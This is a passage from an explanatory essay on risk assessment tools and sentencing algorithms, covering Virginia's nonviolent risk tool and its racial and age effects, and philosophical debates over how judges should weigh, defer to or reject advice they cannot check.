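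Statewide, the tool did not detectably change racial disparities in sentencing, probably because they were already large. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, of about 12% in sentence length according to the working paper. In the published data, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. Differences in risk do not seem to explain this gap, since it barely changed after adjusting for the researchers' own risk score, which used race as a predictor.

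In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac report a more worrying result for the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff. In these judges' courts, after the tool arrived, incarceration of Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences by about 17%, both relative to white defendants, though only the second result is statistically significant at the usual level. This happened partly because Black defendants had higher scores, which affected the recommendations, and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores. A rule against departures would have addressed only the second cause. The jump for any single judge is a noisy measure, and judges who respond strongly to a tool may be unusual in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag and hesitate to generalise from it.

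Virginia revised the nonviolent tool in 2013 and dropped the socioeconomic inputs, including employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no subsequent change in incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending, which is unsurprising if judges had largely stopped responding to the tool's recommendations by then. Officials still complete the tool for drug and property offences, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*.

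### If every judge had complied

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had no discretion. They had to define compliance, because a ticked box recommends diversion without specifying how much, and an empty box adds no recommendation. They tried four definitions in the published appendix. The estimates, rounded here, are changes compared with having no tool.

| People below the cutoff | People above the cutoff | Incarceration overall | Sentence length overall | Incarceration of under-23s, relative to older | Incarceration of Black defendants, relative to white |
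|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Their actual sentence | −19 points | −40% | +12 points | +3 points |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison | Their actual sentence | −7 points | −12% | +8 points | 0 |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison | The average for their score and guideline sentence | +5 points | −20% | +11 points | −2 points |
| No custody | The average for their score and guideline sentence | −7 points | −51% | +16 points | +1 point |

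Under all four definitions, sentences would have been shorter on average, and under three of them, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail. Because judges used their discretion, Virginia missed much of the saving its legislature wanted.

Incarceration of young people would have risen more than it did. The working paper's simulation, which resembles the last row of the table, put the relative rise at 15 points, compared with the 4 points that actually occurred. The table suggests that 15 is a high estimate. Giving everyone above the cutoff an average sentence adds about 4 points, probably because an average of many sentences is almost never zero, so people whom a judge would have spared incarceration count as incarcerated. Even the lowest estimate, 8 points, is twice the actual rise.

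None of the effects on racial disparities in incarceration is statistically significant. In the first version, though, Black defendants' sentences would have become about 18% longer relative to white defendants', which is a statistically significant change. Any racial difference in scores matters more when people on either side of the cutoff are treated more differently.

The simulations do not include reoffending because Stevenson and Doleac considered it too speculative to guess what people in prison would have done if free. Strict compliance would have released more low-risk people, some of whom would have committed crimes that custody prevented. It would also have locked up more young people at the age when they offend most. Nobody has estimated the net effect on crime, so it is unknown how many crimes, if any, the judges' leniency towards the young allowed.

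### Mistakes, other aims, or a weak tool

The Virginia results may mean that judges forecast badly. They may have underestimated the danger posed by a polite 20-year-old, as most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did with some of their defendants. If judges had been correcting the score's errors, they should have been more lenient towards people whom a better forecast rated as safer. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac built a second forecast from more facts and found no relationship between it and judges' departures. So judges do not seem to have used the recorded facts to improve on the score. They may have had private information that neither forecast contained, which this test could not detect.

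Stevenson and Doleac prefer another reading, in which judges knew that young people were risky but spared them because they thought them less to blame. Whether the judges were right is a question about punishment. If this reading is correct, earlier studies may have counted some deliberate leniency as bad forecasting, and the promised benefits of risk tools were too high because judges will not fully use youth, one of the strongest predictors. But the same freedom to depart also produced longer terms for Black defendants, which no legitimate aim of sentencing can justify.

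Judges may also have learned little from the tool that they did not already know. Its AUC was 0.579 in the published appendix, near the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. The researchers' random forest used more information and had statistical advantages over the tool, but its AUC was only 0.591. The researchers note that the tool covers only people convicted of fairly similar low-level offences, which leaves out the easy comparisons that raise other tools' AUCs. In the working paper, each forecast explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

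That percentage sounds worse than it is. Suppose half of a group has a 10% risk of reoffending and the other half has a 20% risk. A tool that sorted everyone into the correct half would explain only about 2% of the variation, because most people in both halves would not reoffend and no one could tell which ones would. Yet knowing which half each person was in would help a court choose whom to divert. The more serious problem with Virginia's tool is that the judge already had most of the facts behind it, and the tick did not convey a probability.

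Many judges behaved as if they didn't find the risk assessment useful. In a statewide survey that the working paper cites, only half said they always or almost always considered it, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training in the tool, so their scepticism may not have come from trying it and finding it inadequate. Some may also have had no treatment or other alternative to offer. Stevenson and Doleac mention research suggesting that Virginia judges divert more low-risk offenders where such options are available, although diversion was also uncommon in many populous counties.

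These explanations can all be partly true, and better records could show how much each contributed. The simplest step would be to have judges write down their own estimate of the risk before passing sentence. A judge who puts a 20-year-old thief's risk at 10% when similar thieves reoffend at 30% has made a forecasting mistake, whereas one who writes 30% and orders probation disagrees with the tool about something else. Virginia's records cannot distinguish the two because judges did not have to give a reason when they ignored the tool's recommendation.

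Another test would include only defendants over 30, for whom youth gives a judge no reason to depart. If deliberate mercy towards the young limited the tool's benefits, the tool should have sorted these older defendants better and reduced reoffending among them for any given number in custody. If it did not, a weak forecast becomes the more likely explanation.

A court could test whether the tool gives judges new information by showing them its score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did for bail, along with the actual reoffending rate for each score. Checking whether judges spared the right young people is harder because it requires comparing strict and lenient judges, as the bail studies did, and courts outside Virginia's larger counties often have only one judge hearing felonies.

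## What if the disagreement is about the purpose of punishment?

A judge may accept a tool's forecast and still depart from its recommendation because he thinks the crime deserves a harsher or lighter sentence. Meehl's test, which counts how often people who overrule a formula turn out to be right, doesn't work here, because nothing a burglar does after his release can show whether he deserved six months or eight.

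The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* (2025) that nobody can currently say which sentence is better in a close case. He bases this on faults he finds in each of the most obvious ways of comparing judges with algorithms.

### Ryberg's argument

False positives and false negatives in risk prediction can do different amounts of harm. Ryberg therefore argues that a less accurate tool may be preferable if its mistakes do less harm, just as a Covid-19 test that missed few infections could be better than one that made fewer mistakes overall.

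Weighing those mistakes requires a view about punishment. Suppose a burglary deserves 12 to 24 months, and a false positive adds six months to the sentence. If the sentence rises from 14 months to 20, the defendant serves six months needlessly but no more than he deserves. If it rises from 22 to 28, the court has also punished him beyond the 24-month limit. Anyone comparing two tools' false positives needs to know where that limit lies. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that even deciding what to predict and how to measure accuracy are normative choices.

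Ryberg also rejects the obvious standard for a sentence recommender, which is whether it proposes the sentences that judges would have passed. Suppose a judge gives eight months because of bias but would otherwise have given six, and the algorithm recommends six. This standard would count the algorithm's recommendation as a mistake, even though it avoids the judge's error. Hospitals want software that catches what radiologists miss, and Ryberg sees no reason to hope for less from a sentencing system.

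The remaining standard is the sentence favoured by the best ethical theory of punishment. In *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ryberg grants that this standard is close to a truism but finds it very hard to apply. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and none of the leading theories specifies how many months a burglar should serve. A consequentialist, who judges punishment by its effects, would need to know whether a seventh month in prison does more good than harm, and the evidence is far too imprecise to show that. A retributivist, who thinks offenders should get what they deserve, can say that worse crimes should bring harsher sentences. But a court could follow that rule and still give 25 years for petty theft, provided it punished worse crimes more severely.

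Some retributivists have tried to set the whole scale of punishments by matching the least serious crime to the mildest punishment and the most serious to the harshest. Ryberg thinks these theories offer only a general framework. When a theorist does name a figure, it can be very far from the sentences courts impose. Andreas von Hirsch, for example, argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes.

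The problem remains even if the judge makes the final decision. To find out whether a recommender improves sentencing, a court would have to compare the sentences judges pass with and without its help, and that comparison needs the missing standard for which sentences are better. Ryberg makes an exception for absurd systems, such as one that recommends life imprisonment for everybody. But if a system recommends six months and the judge feels that eight is right, neither sentence is absurd. He warns in *Punishment and artificial intelligence* (2025) that, without better theories, courts may make such choices on ethically arbitrary grounds.

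### What anyone can still say about a close case

If Ryberg is right, nobody can prove that eight months is the correct sentence, but somebody may still be able to show that it is a bad one. In his own example, the eight months are faulty because of bias, and we can see that without knowing what the crime deserves. It is also a problem if the same judge gave six months last week for a worse burglary, because the worse burglary should get the longer sentence on any scale.

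It is also possible that neither sentence is wrong. Under limiting retributivism, six and eight months may both fall within the range the burglar deserves, and a judge might reasonably choose six just because colleagues do. Ryberg could correctly reply that nobody knows the limits of that range either. Even so, a judge can be fairly confident that two sentences only two months apart are both acceptable.

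Ryberg also considers whether, as a rougher guide, the more lenient of two systems is the better one, since penal theorists of very different schools agree that many courts punish too severely. He finds this helpful only when one system is consistently milder. Suppose one system recommends 3, 6 and 8 months for three offenders, the other recommends 4, 3 and 9, and all six figures are too high. No retributivist has explained how to choose between the two systems.

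A judge with a single case doesn't have that difficulty. Under this guide, the judge would choose six months over eight, whether the six was the judge's own figure or the algorithm's. The guide therefore favours downward departures over upward ones. But it is only a weak reason to choose the lower sentence, because the theorists' consensus is about sentences in general, not this burglary, and a legislature may have considered their view and rejected it.

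### Taking an average of the experts

The philosopher Thomas Douglas has proposed a way to compare sentencing algorithms despite the disagreement between theories of punishment. Ryberg describes it in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms* (2024). Under Douglas's "Expert Agreement Criterion", experts with different views on punishment would each choose the best sentence in a range of cases. The mean or median answer for each case becomes the target, and the better algorithm comes closer to the targets overall. Douglas offers this as a rule of thumb that will very probably pick the better algorithm, and he doesn't claim that a sentence is right because it matches the average.

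Ryberg has three objections to Douglas's proposal to average the experts' recommended sentences. Experts disagree about the type of punishment as well as its length, and prison and a treatment order cannot be averaged. An average may also satisfy nobody. If a consequentialist recommends one year and a retributivist three, both will regard two years as wrong. Finally, the experts' theories are too undeveloped to produce figures to average.

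The objection about the one-year and three-year sentences is weaker than it looks. If one of the two experts is right, a two-year sentence is certain to be wrong by one year, while either expert's own figure might be wrong by two. A cautious court could prefer the smaller certain error. The objection that the theories don't produce figures is harder to answer. Experts would no doubt name figures if asked, but they might be drawing on intuition and familiarity with local sentences, which judges already have.

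Douglas's criterion could show that, over a hundred burglaries, a judge's sentences tend to be two months above the panel's targets, while the recommendations stay close to them. If that judge were deciding between six months and eight, the pattern would be a good reason to distrust the eight, even though the criterion can't assess the single case. A court that has never assembled a panel can't give its judges this comparison.

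### Could a theory produce the number?

Frej Klem Thomsen is more optimistic about algorithms than Ryberg. *Iudicium ex Machinae* (Thomsen 2020) argues that some sentences are just and that a well-designed program would come closer to them than judges do. A theory of punishment determines which facts matter and how much. A person can enter the facts that call for judgement, such as whether there are mitigating circumstances, and a computer is much better than a person at combining many weighted factors. Thomsen also argues that if ethics has no right answers, as a critic might object, then using the program can't be morally wrong either.

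To deal with disagreement, Thomsen suggests weighting each theory of punishment by how likely it is to be true. Suppose we are 45% confident in a theory that recommends 30 days in prison, 30% confident in one that recommends 180, and 25% confident in one that recommends 135. The weighted average is about 101 days.

Thomsen acknowledges that a simple average won't work if theories disagree about how bad each error is, and that many regard punishing too much as worse than punishing too little. The effect can be very large. In the table, the three theories and the confidence in each stay the same, and only how bad it is to miss the right sentence changes.

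| How bad is a wrong sentence? | Best compromise |
|---|---|
| The harm grows with the square of the error | 101 days |
| Every day of error is equally bad | 135 days |
| A day too many is twice as bad as a day too few | 30 days |

In the second row, lengthening the sentence from 101 days to 135 moves it away from a theory we are 45% confident in and towards two in which our combined confidence is 55%. In the third row, doubling the harm assigned to excessive punishment outweighs that small majority. So such a program would need an answer to another disputed moral question before it could recommend anything.

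*A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019) recounts how American officials came close to attempting such a program in the 1980s. Congress had told the new U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for federal judges, and in 1986 the commission set up one committee to work from desert and another from crime control. The crime-control committee had data on much of the federal system but never produced a workable draft. The desert committee tried to list and quantify every harm an offence could cause. In one version, users had to take the fourth root of the property damage, so that $160,000 of damage counted twice as much as $10,000. Other commissioners called the draft unworkable, and the final guidelines relied more on judges' past sentencing practice.

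That history supports Ryberg's doubts, although one failure in 1986 doesn't show that the task is impossible. Thomsen also worries that politicians who gain votes by promising harsher punishment might choose the theory behind the program, and that the program would remove judges who now soften the results. He concludes that courts perhaps shouldn't try to automate sentencing, even though it would be desirable in principle.

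If a program of the kind Thomsen describes had recommended the six months, the judge would have a strong reason to accept it. But Malaysia's recommender learns from past sentences, and Thomsen thinks that training a program on such data is practically pointless. A program can learn to forecast rain from records of when it rained, but there is no such record of which past sentences were just. His argument therefore gives a Malaysian magistrate no reason to defer to the recommender.

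### Comparing with what courts do now

*Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao that takes past practice as its starting point. A system would learn from a large set of past sentences and show each judge "a particularized snapshot of the central tendency" in similar cases. Judges could depart from it, and Chiao would encourage them to do so in highly unusual cases. They would give reasons for their sentences, and each new sentence would be added to the data.

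Chiao argues that we should compare such a system with current courts, which are also far from ideal. In one four-year period, a federal judge in Nebraska gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague gave in similar cases. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agree that a gradual improvement is worth having, but reply that nobody can recognise one without knowing the ideal.

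Their reply is right about the general level of sentences. If a system lowered every burglary sentence by two months, we would need a view about how burglary should be punished to say whether that was progress. The reply is less convincing about the Nebraska judges, because we can object to the choice of courtroom doubling a prison term without an exact theory of how drug crime should be punished.

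Chiao's proposal gives the most practical advice for a judge who favors eight months when the algorithm recommends six. If the judge favors eight because of something unusual, such as a threatening note the burglar left for the householder, the judge should depart from the recommendation and explain why. If the judge simply takes burglary more seriously than colleagues do, the judge should give six months. Otherwise, the man will serve two extra months because his case came before this judge.

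### When common practice is the problem

A recommendation learned from past sentences reflects what judges usually do. If judges usually punish burglary too severely, a judge who follows the recommendation repeats their error. Ryberg argues that making sentences more uniform may then be no improvement.

Suppose a burglary deserves two months, but one judge gives three and another gives nine. A recommender proposes the average, six, and the judges move towards it, giving five and seven instead. Their errors change from one and seven months to three and five, so the total error is still eight months. One burglar's sentence is two months longer than before, and the other's is two months shorter.

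Ryberg concedes in a footnote that the change would be an improvement if each further month of excessive punishment were worse than the one before, because the nine-month sentence would then be especially bad. He says he knows of nobody who has defended this view. But Thomsen reports that on many theories the harm grows faster than the error. If squared error is the right measure, as in the earlier calculations about partial departures, the change reduces the total from 50 to 34.

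Equal treatment might also matter for its own sake. Ryberg considers putting equality above giving the right level of punishment, but then a court that wrongly gave one petty thief 20 years would have to give the next one 20 as well. If equality always came second, the smallest improvement in the average level of punishment would justify enormous differences between judges. Weighing the two seems more sensible, but nobody has worked out how to do it.

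These difficulties are serious when a recommender changes the average sentence. They matter much less if the average stays at six months and only the spread shrinks, because anyone who gives equality some weight will then favour the narrower spread. Ryberg's case against using such systems to reduce disparity seems overstated on this point.

The alternative is to train the system on the sentences that past offenders should have received. Someone would have to work these out for a very large number of cases, because a system trained on too few might lump violent bank robbers together with purse snatchers. And if the results differed greatly from the penalties set by the legislature, courts couldn't use the system even if it were a good guide. Ryberg calls the choice between the two kinds of data the dilemma of AI-based sentencing, because courts can use a system trained on actual sentences,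 but it may not improve anything.

A judge who corrects a shared injustice may also add to disparity. If burglary deserves two months and every other judge gives six, a judge who gives four brings one burglar's sentence closer to what he deserves but leaves him better off than others who did the same thing. The departure is easier to defend if the judge would do the same for every similar burglar and other judges could adopt the reason. A change in the law after the period covered by the system's data is a good example of such a reason, unlike a general feeling that a young man seems decent.

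An upward departure to eight months corrects a shared error only if common practice is too lenient. It can be, and many people think courts were once too lenient about violence within marriage. But a judge who departs upward for this reason needs an argument about the whole category of crime.

Departures also keep the data informative about judges' views. Suppose judges' opinions change until most of them think burglary deserves four months, but all of them follow a recommendation of six. Every new sentence added to the system will be six months, so the data will never show the change. In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, Poama raises an objection to such systems that he calls "epistemic free-riding". The name fits this problem well, since a judge who copies the average benefits from colleagues' thinking without contributing any.

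### Philosophy anchoring

A risk score can affect both what a judge believes about the offender and how much weight the judge gives each purpose of punishment. Donohue calls the second effect "philosophy anchoring". Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a definite piece of information, often a number. Advisory guidelines can also anchor a judge, but the starting point they provide may already reflect several purposes. A risk score concerns only incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking someone up. COMPAS displays its scores as bar charts running from one to ten. The file usually has no similar chart for what the offender deserves or for his chances of reform, so the judge may give the most weight to his dangerousness.

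Donohue thinks this problem is specific to machine learning, because judges will hesitate to override such sophisticated tools. That seems doubtful, since the published COMPAS formula is a short weighted sum, and a points table produces an equally definite number.

Experiments offer some support for the main idea. Green and Chen (2021) describe two earlier experiments with imaginary sentencing cases in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence after seeing a risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In the other, 340 judges became more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. Neither result shows a change in values, because the participants may only have revised their estimates of the risk.

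Green and Chen separated the two possibilities in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public by measuring how likely people were to detain a defendant at each level of risk they perceived. If two groups both put a defendant's risk at 40%, but the group that saw a score detains him more often, the score has changed more than their forecast. In the bail cases, participants who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a parallel task about government loans, the scores made people more cautious at every level of risk and reduced lending by 8.3%.

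The participants weren't judges, and the effect in the bail cases was small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. Virginia's judges continued to show leniency to young offenders with high scores, so judges who see a score evidently still consider at least some other aims.

Still, a judge can check for philosophy anchoring by asking whether the score revealed anything new. Suppose a judge would have given a burglar 14 months before seeing the score, and leans toward 20 after it. If the score revealed a danger the judge had underestimated, the increase may be justified, provided the crime deserves that much. If the judge already expected the man to reoffend, the score has only drawn more attention to that risk, and 14 months still better reflects the judge's own view.

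### Mercy and the individual case

Dagan and Baron (2023) argue in *The Compassionate Computer* that how well mercy suits an algorithm depends on the kind of mercy. What they call "justice" mercy shortens a sentence when the normal one would be disproportionate for this person, such as a very ill man who would suffer more in prison. A programmer can write a rule for that. "Pure" mercy departs from what justice requires and is unpredictable, so no rule can state it in advance. They think an algorithm could take account of it mainly by learning from past cases.

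With justice mercy, a judge only has to avoid reducing a sentence for an illness that the system has already counted. Pure mercy is harder to handle. Suppose judges let one burglar in ten go free out of mercy and give the other nine ten months each. A system that reports the average will recommend nine months for all ten. That is too long for the burglar who receives mercy, and it takes a month off the others' sentences for no reason. Such a system could also learn which people judges tend to spare. If it learned from Virginia's sentences, it could copy the longer terms for Black defendants along with the leniency towards the young.

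A related complaint is that no formula can do justice to an individual. Donohue reports that federal judges raised this complaint about the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines, which were mandatory until 2005. The top of each sentencing range could be at most 25% above the bottom, and judges saw aggravating and mitigating facts they could not consider. The complaint is weaker against a recommendation that judges may reject.

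Thomsen answers that every case has endless unique features, including the offender's hair colour and the weather in Marrakesh, but only a few matter to the sentence, and a program can include those. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) describes how systems can build a unique profile of each offender by combining fixed facts, such as age, with changeable ones, such as employment.

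Thomsen's answer works best for facts that someone anticipated. If the judge hears an unlisted fact, Thomsen would let the judge enter it as a mitigating circumstance. The program must then either give every such circumstance the same weight, whether the burglar was nursing a dying parent or had merely apologised, or let the judge set the weight. A judge who sets the weight is individualizing the sentence in the ordinary way.

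Donohue also holds that the meeting between one judge and one defendant has moral value in itself. That gives the judge a reason to listen but not to depart from the recommendation, because a judge who listens to the burglar, considers what he says and then gives him the recommended six months has still judged him in person.

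## Can a judge have a principled reason to accept or reject advice that cannot be checked?

A judge who cannot check a recommendation seems to have to either trust it blindly or reject it on a hunch. Suppose a system reads a burglar's entire case file, several hundred pages long, and estimates a 60% chance that he will reoffend within two years. The judge has read the same file and estimates 35%. The burglar's crime could deserve either prison or probation, and the court reserves prison for burglars who are more likely than not to reoffend. The system's estimate therefore points to prison and the judge's to probation. The system gives no reasons, and nobody can trace how it combined the information in the file.

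The judge can't accept or reject the 60% on its merits, because accepting it would require showing that the system weighed everything correctly, and rejecting it would require showing that the system gave some fact the wrong weight. But the judge can still have a good second-order reason, which is a reason about the source of the advice rather than about the burglar. For example, a patient who can't read an X-ray may accept a radiologist's report because the radiologist is usually right, or reject it because the name on the X-ray is someone else's. A judge's second-order reason is principled if the judge can state it and would act on it wherever it holds, including when the judge likes the system's answer.

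A judge may be unable to check a tool's advice because the tool's owner keeps the formula secret or because the formula is too complex to follow. Thomsen suggests testing for both by asking whether the person can reliably predict the output from the input. A judge can do this with the Public Safety Assessment, but not with COMPAS or a random forest. The dilemma is therefore much less serious for a simple tool with a public formula.

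### Letting the advice replace one's own view

One answer is pre-emption, which means the judge should let the advice replace their own reasons on the question instead of weighing it alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and may dislike fines, but leaves both facts out of the decision.

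Raz's argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose someone who is wrong more often than an authority gives its view extra weight but still sometimes overrules it. Their error rate falls to the authority's only in the cases where they give way. In the earlier example, the system is right in 70% of cases and the judge in 65%, and they disagree in 440 cases out of 1,000. If the judge gives way in half of those, with no special insight into which half, 675 of the 1,000 decisions will be right, compared with 700 if the judge always gives way.

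Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right in 62.5% of cases on average. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75%.

On this view, the judge should adopt the 60% estimate and send the burglar to prison. Averaging the two estimates would give 47.5% and lead to probation, but by Raz's reasoning, averaging only reintroduces the less reliable estimate.

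Raz limits his argument to cases with "no other relevant information available". This condition roughly holds in the burglar's case, because the judge and the system read the same file. If the judge learned something relevant at the hearing, the condition no longer holds, and the argument gives no reason to ignore it.

### Treating the advice as strong evidence

Lackey rejects pre-emption altogether. She thinks people should treat expert advice as evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. She objects mainly that pre-emption leaves people unable to recognise terrible advice. Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only see that the prescription is absurd by comparing it with other knowledge about pills, which, as Lackey points out, means weighing the doctor's advice against that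 knowledge.

She also objects that pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and that it leaves people helpless if they later lose faith in an authority. A judge who learned that a system was faulty after relying on it for ten years might no longer notice the facts needed to decide without it.

Against the track-record argument, Lackey notes that a person could follow an authority every time simply because its advice always outweighs the other evidence, and would get the same results as with pre-emption. The person could do even better by following the authority except when they are certain, or in a position to know, that it is wrong.

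Lackey's exception for judges who know the system is wrong can only improve decisions, since nobody can know something false. But a judge may be unable to tell whether she knows the system is wrong or merely feels certain of it. Departing from the algorithm's recommendations made most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study less accurate, and it seems unlikely that they all felt unsure. Lackey's exceptions therefore help only judges whose certainty is a reliable sign that they are right.

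Her view doesn't settle the burglar's case until somebody decides how much weight the system's estimate deserves. If it counts as much as the judge's, the combined estimate is 47.5% and the burglar gets probation. If it counts twice as much, the combined estimate is 51.7% and the burglar goes to prison. The judge would need to know how well each of them has done on similar cases, which a defender of pre-emption would also want to know.

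Other philosophers have defended pre-emption against these objections. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) replies to Lackey, and *Preemptive Authority* argues that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so outrageousness alone can't justify rejecting one. It instead allows undercutting evidence, which casts doubt on the source but has no bearing on whether the answer is true. For example, a mislabelled X-ray undercuts a doctor's diagnosis, but the patient looking healthy doesn't, because that is evidence about the diagnosis itself. If pre-emption permits undercutting evidence, its defenders and critics can agree on many of the cases in which a judge should reject a system's advice.

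### Why disagreement alone is not enough

David Christensen argues in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that people should assess someone who disagrees with them without relying "on the reasoning behind" their own original belief. Otherwise an amateur could dismiss any number of experts on the ground that they had reached the wrong conclusion. Under this principle, which Christensen calls Independence, a judge cannot conclude that the system made a mistake just because it reported a high risk and the judge thinks the file shows a low one.

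Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes two friends who are equally good at judging close finishes in horse races, disagree about many races, and never learn the official results. If one of them assumed a 70% chance of being right in each disagreement, that friend would gradually become convinced of being the better judge without gaining any evidence of it. Similarly, a judge who assumes a 70% chance of being right in each of 100 disagreements with a system, and never learns what happened to the defendants, has no evidence that the system made 70 errors.

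Elga's alternative is for a person to ask what chance they would have given themselves, before working through the question, of being right if a disagreement arose. With the accuracy rates above, the burglar's judge should answer 44%, which favours the system. The circumstances of the disagreement can change that figure. If two friends disagree on a hot day and one of them can't think straight in hot weather, the other should be more confident of being right.

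The absurdity of an answer can also be a reason to reject it. Elga borrows a case from Christensen in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one says each owes $28 while the other says $280. The first friend can reasonably trust the $28, because answers that look so absurd are usually mistakes. A judge could likewise reject a 99% risk estimate for a first-time shoplifter, unless outputs that looked absurd in the past had often proved correct.

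The principle can count against a judge who has read the file well. Suppose the evidence does support 35%. Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that good reasoning should count for something even when someone disagrees with it. Christensen accepts that the original evidence still matters, but replies that a person who reasons well and then encounters misleading evidence can rationally give way. A judge who defers to a system with an excellent record has made a reasonable decision, even if the system is wrong in that case and the result is bad.

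Christensen also describes a drug trial in which each participant has a 50% chance of receiving a pill that impairs their algebra without their noticing, and otherwise receives a placebo. Participants should be less confident in their algebraic answers even if they received the placebo. Judges sometimes have comparable evidence about themselves. A bail judge may know that colleagues became harsher for several shifts after hearing that someone on release had killed a person. In the week after hearing such news, that judge has a reason to distrust an unusually severe impression of a defendant, even if it seems well-founded.

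The exact wording of Independence is still disputed. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples and defends a revised version.

Independence has much less force when the disagreement is about what burglary deserves. Elga describes two friends who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Neither has a neutral way to rate the other's moral judgement, so neither has to treat the other as equally reliable. A judge and a sentence recommender are in a similar position, since no record shows which of them has been right about what offenders deserve. The judge may still have reason to follow common practice for the sake of equal treatment, but that reason doesn't depend on the recommender being morally reliable.

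### Can an AI system be an authority?

Philosophers wrote most of this work with human experts in mind. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Rico Hauswald's argument that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because the knowledge gap between the system and its user resembles the one between an expert and a layperson. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate it is. According to a summary of that paper in IBME's *New Publication*, such systems can have only a weak authority in certain contexts.

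A judge deciding the burglar's case doesn't need to settle the dispute over whether the system counts as an expert. If its estimates are reliably better than the judge's, that is a reason to use them, just as people have reason to use thermometers, which have no expertise.

Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that pre-emption is riskier with AI than with people. Users may assume that a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns the listener that something is wrong, but an AI system often gives no such sign. A user who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output also has no reasons left on the question.

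Lange's alternative is to defer to a proven system by default, but to withhold or revisit that deference in four situations: the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He presents this as weighing all the evidence, but in practice it is close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions, because a judge who finds none of the four is supposed to accept the output.

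For the default to apply, Lange requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when to make an exception, and he thinks few current systems qualify. That standard would be hard for sentencing tools to meet, since Fazel and colleagues found that validation studies of them rarely report calibration.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* also describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. A judge who receives only a number has no reasoning to engage with and can scrutinize only where the number came from.

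### A record that justifies acceptance

The best reason to accept a forecast that cannot be checked is a measured record on similar cases. The judge needs to know whom the researchers tested, what they counted as reoffending, and when and where they ran the test, because an overall accuracy figure may not hold for defendants like the one in court. For example, a system that is right about 70% of all defendants might be right about only 55% of burglars in their early twenties.

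The same accuracy rate is stronger evidence of skill when it comes from more cases. A tool no better than a coin toss would get at least 14 out of 20 yes-or-no predictions right about 6% of the time, so 14 out of 20 is weak evidence of skill. The same tool would have practically no chance of getting at least 700 out of 1,000 right.

The judge also needs to know how the system's accuracy compares with that of judges, preferably in cases where they and the system disagreed. If local judges with the same file are right 75% of the time, the system's 70% accuracy is no reason to defer to it. The selective labels problem makes this comparison difficult, as the bail studies showed, and an individual judge could not carry it out. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) considers how experts and laypeople can divide the work of identifying an authority. Courts could divide it by paying independent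 statisticians to test the system and giving every judge the results in plain language.

A sentence recommender can't have a record of this kind, because nobody can observe the correct sentence. The main reason to follow its recommendations is still consistency.

### Reasons that justify rejection

A judge can have good grounds to reject an output without knowing how the system weighed the factors. The table gives an example of each kind of ground and the information the judge would need.

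| Reason to reject | Example | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| An input was wrong | The system counted a robbery by another man with the same name | Which facts about this defendant the system used |
| The case is unlike the training data | The developers used only records of men over 30 | Whom the data covered, where and when |
| A decisive fact never reached the system | An injury after the assessment left the burglar unable to walk | What the system received, and on what date |
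| The system used a factor the law forbids | The burglar's ethnicity was an input | The full list of inputs, and whether anyone tested for stand-ins |
| The output answers a different question | The system predicts any new arrest, and the judge is asking about violence | Exactly which outcome it predicts, and over what period |

Judges could easily misuse these grounds, since every defendant differs from the training data somehow and every file leaves something out. A ground should be independent of whether the judge agrees with the recommendation, so one check is to ask whether the judge would have raised the same point if the system had agreed with them. For example, a judge who rejects a system's high scores because its developers used data from another state, but relies on its low scores, has some other reason for rejecting the high ones.

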